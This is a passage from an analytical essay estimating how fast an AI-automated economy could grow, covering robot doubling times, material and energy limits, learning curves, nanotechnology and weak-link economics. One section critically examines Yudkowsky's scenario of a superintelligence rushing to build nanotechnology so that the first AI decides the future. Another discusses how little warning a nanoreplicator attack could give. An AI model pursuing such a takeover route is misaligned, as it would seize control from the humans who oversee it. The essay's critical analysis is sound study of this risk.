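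Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies an average delay of less than three months. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He finds that even with an average delay of two years for buildings, the economy would double in about a year and a half, so slow construction alone can't bring growth back down to the rates people are used to.

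### Offices, old steel mills and solar panels

The series contains two other rates, 1.15 and 0.48 a year, which correspond to doublings in about seven and seventeen months. Both assume emergency hours and leave out capital that exists only because people work in industry, such as offices and drivers' cabs. They apparently also leave out construction delays, because Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a rate of only 0.88 for the same economy with delays included.

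The two rates differ because the higher one assumes the present mix of fuels, while for the lower one Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity, all generated by ordinary utility-scale solar panels. A gas-fired power station is fairly cheap to build and its fuel is bought as it runs, but almost the entire cost of solar power comes before the panel produces anything. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the switch raises the payback time of electricity generation from about a month to 1.6 years. An economy that runs on those panels can't grow faster than 1 / 1.6, or roughly 0.64 a year, and the cost of everything else lowers that limit to 0.48. Panels with a shorter payback time would raise the limit, but they would need new technology.

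Known methods could also make growth faster than in Part 1. For seventy years American engineers have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. With free labour, the economy of 1947 would have grown more than twice as fast as today's. If robots made labour almost free, a steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of equipment.

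Binder lets his model choose among production methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, closes part of the gap between average and leading plants, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate of the growth rate is then between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper end is poorly supported, because the AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be without measurements, and because many products have changed too much since 1947 for a fair comparison. Removing offices and cabs is much easier to defend, since a factory without people doesn't need them.

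### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if it already has the right mix of output. The US economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would be 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction nearly 20 percent instead of 5.

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the economy could change over. His model holds consumption at today's level and puts the rest of output into growth. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest because they are already large and need expensive plant. At present hours, they take 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Emergency hours shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but adding a half-year construction delay and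 a 50 percent limit on reinvestment raises it to 4.3 years again, and the second doubling then takes 2.3 years.

Binder's essay gives these same figures of four years and then two. With a one-year delay and only 30 percent of output reinvested, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most existing buildings and a demolished house yields little that a factory needs.

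A simpler model shows how much depends on early investment. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into a separate automated economy, which grows at the rate λ and reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the new economy matches the old one in size after

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λk/s) years.

With λ at 0.6 and k at 3, this takes 4.5 years if s is 13 percent, about the share of output that Americans now invest in physical capital, and 12.5 years if s is 0.1 percent. Reluctant investors could therefore delay an industrial explosion by years, but a small group that kept reinvesting would eventually catch up if nobody stopped it.

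Going from 100,000 working robots to a billion takes 13.3 doublings, or over 13 years if the number doubles every year. The table compares estimates of how long it would take at the growth rates above.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's payback at Binder's price, without new factories | 6 weeks | 1.5 years |
| One robot's payback at $100,000, without new factories | 5 months | 5.5 years |
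| Input-output, present fuels, no delays | 7 months | 8 years |
| Either of Davidson and Hadshar's methods, after adjustment | about 1 year | 13 years |
| Input-output with delays, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 16 years |
| Input-output, solar electricity, no delays | 1.4 years | 19 years |
| Input-output with delays and consumption | 2.2 years | 29 years |

The first two rows show the result of mistaking a payback time for a doubling time. The estimates in the other rows differ by less than a factor of four, although they start from different data. One to two years is a reasonable central range for the doubling time with known methods.

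Robots could at first multiply faster than the economy as a whole because they start as such a small part of it. In Binder's model, at emergency hours, the number of robots grows from 100,000 to about 20 million in four years, doubling roughly every six months. If it then doubled once a year, it would reach a billion about nine and a half years after the start. Epoch AI's study of the supply of robot parts found that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand jumped, which offers some support for the model's early years. But the model assumes that fully capable robots exist on the first day and that investors believe in them, so any time spent developing the robots would add to these estimates.

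### Whether raw materials would run out

A billion robots would need far less metal than the mines, factories and power stations around them. At 70 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 70 million tonnes, roughly half the weight of the cars the world makes in a year.

Copper has the tightest supply of the major metals. The ore miners dig was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would require mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, ore grades would fall close to 0.1 percent. Below that, copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminium cable that carries the same current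 weighs half as much, though it is thicker.

Binder expects even large increases in mining costs to have little effect, because mining is such a small part of output. He estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Iron, the most important metal for machinery, would hardly get scarcer.

Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that switched to solar power with batteries would grow at 0.45 a year at the costs projected for 2030, and one that switched to nuclear power at 0.50. The solar figure allows for only four hours of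 storage, so running factories through the night would require more batteries and slow growth.

Sunlight sets a much higher limit. Panels covering the Earth, as efficient as the best laboratory cells, would supply about a thousand times as much energy as people now use, enough for ten doublings of energy use. Binder cites Carl Shulman's 2023 case for very fast growth. Shulman expected AI to change the economy far more radically than most economists do. With known methods, shortages would slow such growth, particularly during the switch from oil, but wouldn't stop it within the first few doublings.

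### Robots, chips and the will to build

All these estimates depend on robots that can do the work, and Binder argues that AGI would provide them. An AI able to do every remote job would have to master animation and mechanical engineering, which require the same spatial reasoning and physical prediction as running a machine. The machines themselves have long been good enough, but they lacked a cheap and capable controller. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them too.

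The history of remote control is weaker evidence about cost, because people used it where nobody could safely go and paid whatever it took, whereas a factory robot has to compete on cost with a paid worker. Lee's objection that robots wear out, like the one that keeps coming back with a worn elbow motor, also applies here. Binder's tenfold-cost case roughly allows for this, since a robot that lasts a tenth as long is no worse than one that costs ten times as much. Poor durability would then lengthen the doubling time by months rather than decades. The calculation can't account for jobs that robots can't do at any price.

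Nearly free labour also requires cheap computing. Binder assumes that an AI needs about as much computing power as one estimate for the human brain. On that assumption, a $425,000 server does the work of about 130 people, at $3,300 each. The plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, the equipment to replace a person earning $70,000 a year would cost $330,000 and take nearly five years to pay for itself. Replying to readers as djbinder, he accepted that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, though he expected them to fall quickly.

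He also doubted that chip factories would limit overall growth, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. But he hadn't investigated this in detail, and he acknowledged that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. An input-output table treats every dollar of electronics as interchangeable, so it can't show a shortage of one machine that only one company knows how to make. Such a shortage would matter most in the first few years, when demand for AI chips would be growing much faster than the economy.

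The assumption most likely to make the estimates too slow is that technology doesn't improve. Binder doesn't expect this to hold for more than a few doublings, because by then AIs would far outnumber human researchers. His calculation also assumes that robots do every task the growing industries need. If some tasks prove hard to automate, he argues that workers no longer needed for the others could do them for a while.

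In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This objection is correct and applies to all three methods. An input-output table records what a steel mill needs, but not whether anyone will want to build a thousand more. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment.

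In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the interview Grilo shared, Binder argues, however, that rivalry makes restraint unstable. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that saw itself falling behind would have a strong reason to reinvest more, but also reasons to seek an agreement or attack the other country's factories.

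## Estimating how far new technology could shorten the doubling time

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double about once a year assumes that technology stays the same. As the machines multiplied, AIs would presumably improve them, and each improvement would shorten later doublings. Past falls in the cost of manufactured goods are one guide to how much shorter the doublings could become. Physics also sets limits on growth that new technology can't remove.

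### Learning from production

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns, called experience curves or learning curves, for many other products. If the cost of robots and the factories that make them halves, the same output pays for twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects this to happen after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, with three as a middle value. That middle value comes from a study of how much research it takes to raise productivity across the economy, which is only loosely comparable to an experience curve.

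Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With the middle value, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes 13.3 doublings:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.08 = 5.7 years.

The last term is the remaining 1.3 doublings, which take about three weeks each. The total is 5.7 years, compared with 13.3 years without any learning. The first six doublings take four and a half of the 5.7 years, so the total still depends mostly on the early pace. If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the total would be about 4.1 years.

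*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fitted experience curves to 51 products. The table uses the results for five of those products, along with Forethought's middle value, and assumes in each case that the first doubling takes a year.

| Learning curve | Doublings of total production that halve the cost | Years to a billion robots |
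|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Solar panels | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Forethought's middle value | 3 | 5.7 |
| Primary aluminium | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Primary magnesium | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Wind turbines | 14 | 13.3 |

Nobody knows which row robots belong in. Forethought cites the investment firm ARK Invest's estimate of one doubling, but the firm did not publish its data.

It is also unclear whether experience causes the fall in cost. Production of most of the 51 products grew at a fairly steady rate, and Lafond and colleagues found that a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, predicted costs almost as well. Solar panels halved in cost about every 5.7 years, while total production doubled every 2.2 years. If experience caused the fall, 13.3 doublings in five years would halve the cost five times. But if research elsewhere or cheaper materials caused it, the cost would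 not quite halve in five years, and the 13.3 doublings would take about nine and a half years. AI would speed up the research too, though the experiments would still take time.

The robots' suppliers would also learn more slowly than the robot makers. The stock of robots can double 13 times because it starts at 100,000, whereas aluminium makers have already been producing for more than a century. On the curve in the table, quadrupling the total amount of aluminium ever made would cut its cost by only a quarter. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back everything that depends on it.

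These problems get much worse over longer extrapolations. Forethought extends its curves to the largest robot population that sunlight could support. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billion times as many as exist today, or 30 doublings. If costs halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours. If costs halved with every doubling, it would fall to a thirtieth of a second, which is absurdly short for anything a factory has to assemble. On the wind-turbine curve, it would still be about twelve weeks.

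Of the 51 products, only transistors and memory chips have records that cover about 30 doublings. The record for ethylene, a common industrial chemical, covers two. In Lafond and colleagues' basic model, a forecast from ten years of data is typically off by ten times as much after thirty years as after one. The curves are therefore reasonable evidence that the doubling time would fall from a year to a few months over the first six or so doublings, but poor evidence about where it would stop falling.

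### How quickly a power supply could copy itself

Energy may set a firmer limit, because making anything requires it. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day, doubling about once a week.

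Ordinary solar panels take a year or more to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. In June 2026 Binder calculated how short that time could get if engineers designed the whole system to copy itself quickly and last only a year. An economy whose power supply doubles within weeks loses little by replacing its panels every year.

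His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down, as farmers do with plastic mulch. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel converts a quarter of that to electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring cut the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, or about 0.10 megajoules per watt of average output.

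The full system also has to store power for the night and carry it 1,000 kilometres. One watt supplied for a day is 0.0864 megajoules, so dividing the energy needed to make each part, in megajoules per watt, by 0.0864 gives its share of the payback time in days.

| Part of the system | Megajoules to build, per watt delivered | Days of output |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to charge the batteries | 0.15 | 1.8 |
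| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into moving the electricity. A factory built next to the panels and run only in daylight could have a payback time of 1.7 days. The batteries turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They lose nearly half the energy that goes in, but the ore takes almost no energy to obtain. Over 1,000 kilometres, the batteries save energy overall, because a line without storage has to carry most of the day's power around noon and needs about two and a half times as much metal.

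### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

If factories took no energy to build, a payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every seven days. But smelters and battery plants do take energy to build, and fast growth raises that energy per unit of output, as it does for robot factories. In an economy growing at a rate r, the average machine is only 1/r old, so it has made little output over which to spread the energy used to build it.

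Binder estimates a breakeven time for each step in production: how long the plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. For an aluminium smelter this is 16 days. If a step adds T days to the payback time when its plant is free, and the plant's breakeven time is b, then the step adds T × (1 + r × b) days once the plant is included. Adding up every step gives

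payback time = 10.4 + 154r,

with r measured per day. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the fastest possible growth satisfies

r × (10.4 + 154r) = 1.

The solution is r = 0.054 a day. The payback time rises to nearly 19 days and the doubling time to 13.

Materials also spend time in furnaces and in transit, and most plants take two or three weeks to build. The energy for all this has to come from the smaller economy that existed when the work began. These delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to about 16. Binder's other designs, with different distances and with or without storage, have doubling times between 9 and 23 days. Even if the factories needed as much capital as today's, the doubling time before delays would be 32 days.

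Several parts of the design are unproven. Manufacturers do not make the double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale. The battery's catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Nobody has built the lightweight factories, and an AI model, Claude, estimated their size and how long they would take to build. The assumptions about the transport fleet are especially optimistic. The fleet would break even in 38 days, compared with 732 for American trucking today, largely because its vehicles would run around the clock. Testing whether a panel lasts a year could also take a year, unless engineers trusted artificial aging tests. The 16-day estimate does not include any of this development time.

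Iodine and caesium would run short early. Panels supplying 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, would need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine and 310,000 tonnes of caesium. Known reserves are about 6.3 million tonnes of iodine and at most 190,000 tonnes of caesium. An economy that doubled every 16 days would go from today's energy use to 100 terawatts in under six weeks. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it would cost more, and a different absorbing layer might avoid the need for caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts, while copper would last until panels covered much of the world's land.

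### Chips and robots may be slower to copy than panels

The 16 days apply only to the power supply, and the rest of the economy may grow more slowly. In Binder's model of the present economy with automated labour, making energy free raises the growth rate from 1.15 to 1.5 a year. The doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

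Mining and smelting are simple enough to redesign on paper, and Binder doubts they would slow growth much. Vehicles, robots and chips are harder because they have long supply chains and need precise machinery that is slow to make. Even in his solar design, the plant that makes silicon switches for the converters takes 151 days to break even, nearly ten times as long as the smelter. A factory for advanced processors would presumably take even longer, though nobody has calculated how long.

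The formula for construction delays in the previous section, r = k × e^(−rτ), gives an idea of how much such delays could slow growth. Suppose the whole economy could grow at 20 a year without delays, as the solar power system can, but the average piece of equipment waited three months before it started work, roughly the delay at Tesla's Shanghai factory. Growth would fall to 5.3 a year, a doubling every seven weeks. An economy that doubled in two weeks would therefore need better solar panels and, in every important industry, construction much faster than today's record.

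### What living things prove

Some organisms multiply much faster than any factory. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations can double in about six weeks. Forethought thinks bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so it gives more weight to flies and rats, which have brains and can behave in complex ways. It concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

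Rats prove that a complex, mobile machine can copy itself in weeks, but they get their energy and nearly all their materials ready-made in their food. If a rat population doubled every six weeks for a year, it would need about 400 times as much grain by the end, and the farms that grow the grain do not double every six weeks. Ignoring the farms is the same mistake as treating a robot's payback time as an economy's doubling time.

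Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals. The fastest double in a couple of hours, though they can't generate electricity or support a building. An acorn is closer to what an industrial economy would need. The smallest weigh about a gram, and *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) points out that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. But an oak usually takes decades to produce its first crop.

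Across these examples, smaller things tend to copy themselves faster. One reason is that halving the width of a cube doubles its surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in materials faster for its size. Forethought expects designers to exploit this by making machines ever smaller. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as an open question whether machines would follow the same pattern as organisms. A molecular machine that Freitas and Merkle designed would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match the trend among organisms.

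### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond exactly where the designer wants. This is called molecular nanotechnology, and a machine that does it is called an assembler. Drexler later calculated that a manufacturing system based on the idea could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. An assembler that could make other assemblers might multiply nearly as fast as bacteria and build things that bacteria can't.

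Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because they would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and the atoms would stick to them. In the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes position molecules without them, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

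According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes or ribosomes to do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes work in water, which would rule out making materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler had in mind machines that work without water, for which biology offers no precedent. The ribosome is therefore evidence against Smalley's first objection but not his second. Neither man estimated in the exchange how long it would take to develop an assembler, which matters more for the speed of change than how fast a finished one could run.

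Even a perfect assembler would need energy and give off heat. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined a worst case in which tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), he calculated that a machine that replicates in 100 seconds could in theory consume the living world in about two hours. That figure leaves out the need to spread around the planet and find scarce elements. In the designs of the time, a shortage of sulphur alone could slow the machines by a factor of up to 41.

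Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that the machines release 100 megajoules for every kilogram they process. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which makes 5 × 10²³ joules in total. If the Earth were four degrees warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now. Getting rid of the heat at that rate would take

5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. Faster machines would heat the planet more and so be easier to detect. Chemistry that wasted a thousandth as much energy would cut the time a thousandfold, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

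Freitas concluded that people watching for the heat would have time to respond. McCluskey, who reviewed the calculation, objected that the limit applies to converting everything. The machines could do damage people would regard as total long before they had released most of the heat. By Freitas's figures, heat would hardly slow machines that replicate in 100 seconds until they had converted about 0.001% of living matter. His calculation is therefore better evidence about how fast an industry could grow than about how much warning people would have of an attack.

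By the same arithmetic, an industry would lose most of the advantage of fast assemblers because it must also build their power supply. An assembler that makes its own mass in 1,000 seconds, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, uses 100 kilowatts per kilogram of its mass. To supply this, Binder's panels would have to cover 2,500 square metres and would weigh 250 kilograms. The assembler could copy itself in 17 minutes, but if the panels take as much energy per kilogram, making them as well would take almost three days. Using a different method, Binder similarly estimates that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, but might take only a few days if it did everything on the spot.

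### A rapid route as a chain of steps

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how a superintelligence might develop nanotechnology very quickly. As in the scenario Kelly ridiculed, existing laboratories would make molecules the AI had designed. These would serve as a crude first machine, which would build better ones. Yudkowsky thought the whole sequence might conceivably take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. The details were only an illustration. He argued that an AI thinking far faster than people would look for the quickest available way to act on the physical world, and that the first AI to find one might decide the future for everyone.

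As in any research project, the time for each step is the length of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts made in sequence, and the total is the sum of those times. Suppose there are four steps and each attempt takes two days. If every step works the first time, the route takes eight days. If each step needs five attempts, it takes 40 days. If three steps work the first time and the fourth needs 50 attempts, it takes 106 days. A single difficult step can take longer than all the easy ones combined, so anyone defending the one-week estimate has to justify the number of attempts assumed for every step.

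Some steps look easier than they did in 2008. DeepMind's AlphaFold made protein structures largely predictable in 2020, though it couldn't do any of the other steps. One round of parallel tests could also find molecules that attach to most chosen targets, if the designs succeed as often as OpenAI's protein designs. But attaching to a target is much simpler than working as part of a machine. Parts that work separately may fail together, and nobody can test them together until they exist.

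Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would need far fewer attempts than people do, and that if one route failed there would be others. The first reply is plausible where theory is reliable, but theory is least tested on problems like building a new kind of molecular machine. The second is correct, but the time needed would still be unknown, because every other route has its own steps. Without data on most of the steps, a week can serve as a scenario to prepare for but not as an estimate of the likely time.

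### Dismantling a planet

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation shows how much a long wait matters even when growth is otherwise extremely fast. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could launch probes to every reachable galaxy, which would take a great deal of energy. In their plan, the civilisation would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun. Each new collector would supply power for digging up more of the planet.

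They assume:

- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch arrives as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram.
- Half the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning the material into working collectors takes five years.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting. That is enough to send up the material for another square metre in less than three days. But each new collector takes five years to start working, so almost all of the 31 years is spent waiting, in about six rounds. With a one-year wait and the other assumptions unchanged,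 the total would be roughly ten years.

The five-year figure is a round number chosen to be cautious, and it isn't based on an engineering study. Armstrong and Sandberg also admit that they don't know how to cool Mercury's core as mining exposes it. They assume that self-copying machines and AI will exist at some point in the next few millennia, and their figure excludes the time needed to get the first working mine onto Mercury.

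### Sunlight and waste heat

On Earth, growth would run into limits sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, compare the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 5.5 million exajoules a year, with the 633 exajoules that people now use. The sunlight is about 8,600 times as much, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it. That would take about 60 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the rate they give for growth in AI's electricity demand. It would take 13 years if energy use doubled every year, and seven months if it doubled every 16 days.

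The practical ceiling is lower, because nobody can capture all the sunlight and convert it perfectly. Even if Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, including farms and cities, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only eight doublings above today's 20.

Nuclear fusion could supply more energy than that, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas used this to calculate a limit on the total mass of tiny machines the planet could support. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that after about 14 doublings, waste heat from sources other than sunlight would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The planet would be in serious trouble well before that, since the extra 10¹⁶ watts in Freitas's case of four degrees of warming is about 500 times today's energy use, or nine doublings. Solar power adds less heat because the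 ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more than the sand would.

None of this would stop the first billion robots. At 100 watts each, they would use 0.1 terawatts, about half a percent of the world's current energy supply. The factories, mines and data centres around them would use far more, but even at a hundred times today's level, energy use would have to double more than twice again to reach the four-degree case.

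## Allowing for tasks that stay slow, adoption and refusal

People might prevent the first billion robots from being built, even though physical limits wouldn't. Some jobs may stay with humans because machines do them badly or customers want a person. Firms may take years to reorganise around AI, and governments may forbid some uses of it. The growth rates in the last two sections leave out nearly all of these obstacles.

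### When one of two tasks stays slow

Suppose people get everything they want from two tasks, data analysis and nursing, in quantities X₁ and X₂. Economists often combine such tasks with a formula called CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is above 1, people can rely mostly on whichever task is cheaper. Below 1, each task is of little use without the other, and at zero the two are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of X₁ × X₂.

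The economy starts with one unit of each task, so total output, Y, is 1. AI then makes data analysis a thousand times cheaper, and each analyst does a thousand times as much of it. The table gives the new value of Y.

| σ | Everyone stays in their job | Workers move to where they add most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 500 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Total output rises several hundredfold when the tasks substitute well for each other, but a few times at most when they don't. In that second case, output would rise almost no further even if data analysis took no labor at all. Moving workers helps in the last two rows because nearly all the analysts become nurses, which doubles the amount of nursing.

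Spending moves the same way. At σ = 0.5, if workers can move, data analysis falls from half of all spending to 3 percent. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians to play Beethoven as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs. Services like this become expensive compared with manufactured goods and take a growing share of spending. Growth in the whole economy then falls towards the growth rate of the slow task. If nurses get 0.5 percent more productive each year and everything else is already almost free, output grows by about 0.5 percent a year.

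### Weak links in past and future growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. They found that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks weak links and try to measure how much they matter. If AI perfectly automates tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and workers elsewhere stay where they are, output is multiplied by

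(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost, even with the same improvement in machines. The estimate is weakly supported because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported,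 the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1.

They then project growth in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. An infinite result means only that the model has broken down, but even in this extreme case the acceleration takes decades.

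The blog Conversable Economist (2026) interprets a related essay by Jones as saying that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts much earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. That objection is strong here because both projections start from rates of automation that industries have already experienced, and neither includes an AI that can do all remaining cognitive work soon after its release. They are therefore more useful for the years before AGI than for the years after it.

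### If one task in twenty stays human

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to weak links. The two sides give very different estimates for a simple case in which machines do 19 of every 20 tasks at almost no cost and people have to do the twentieth. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output rises 3.6-fold. Binder says it could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate an 89-fold increase.

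All three numbers fit the CES formula. If f is the share of tasks that stay human, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)) when workers stay in their jobs, and by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)) when everyone can move into the human tasks.

| σ | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.33 | 4.5-fold | 89-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

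When workers displaced by AI move to the human task, the gain is 20 times larger in every row, because 20 times as many people then do that task. Binder's figure is the one for fixed proportions, which is the worst case for substitution. His figure differs from Jones and Tonetti's example because he assumes that people whose jobs AI takes can do the remaining work.

Whether workers can move depends on the work. A former accountant could learn to load lorries in a week but would need many years to become a surgeon. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. AI could coach newcomers but couldn't license them. The "stay" column is therefore the better guide to the first year or two, and the "move" column to the following decade.

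These multiples are upper limits, because they assume unlimited machines for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds nine times the present input to every task, output can rise only tenfold, even with full automation. A 20-fold rise takes 4.3 doublings, or about four to nine years if the economy doubles every one to two years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If they haven't, growth slows sharply.

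Automating the last tasks also raises output more than automating the early ones. With fixed proportions and workers who can move between tasks, output is inversely proportional to the share of tasks not yet automated. Automating one more percent of the original tasks raises output by 1 percent at the start, by 11 percent when a tenth of the tasks are left, and by 100 percent when 2 percent are left. Jones and Tonetti agree that the explosion comes only when the last weak links are automated. A long stretch of ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay ordinary.

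Some jobs can stay human without holding back growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from accessory work, such as crafts or fine dining. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of accessory work, and the price of that work doesn't rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as computing power. This is a long-run result with no dates attached.

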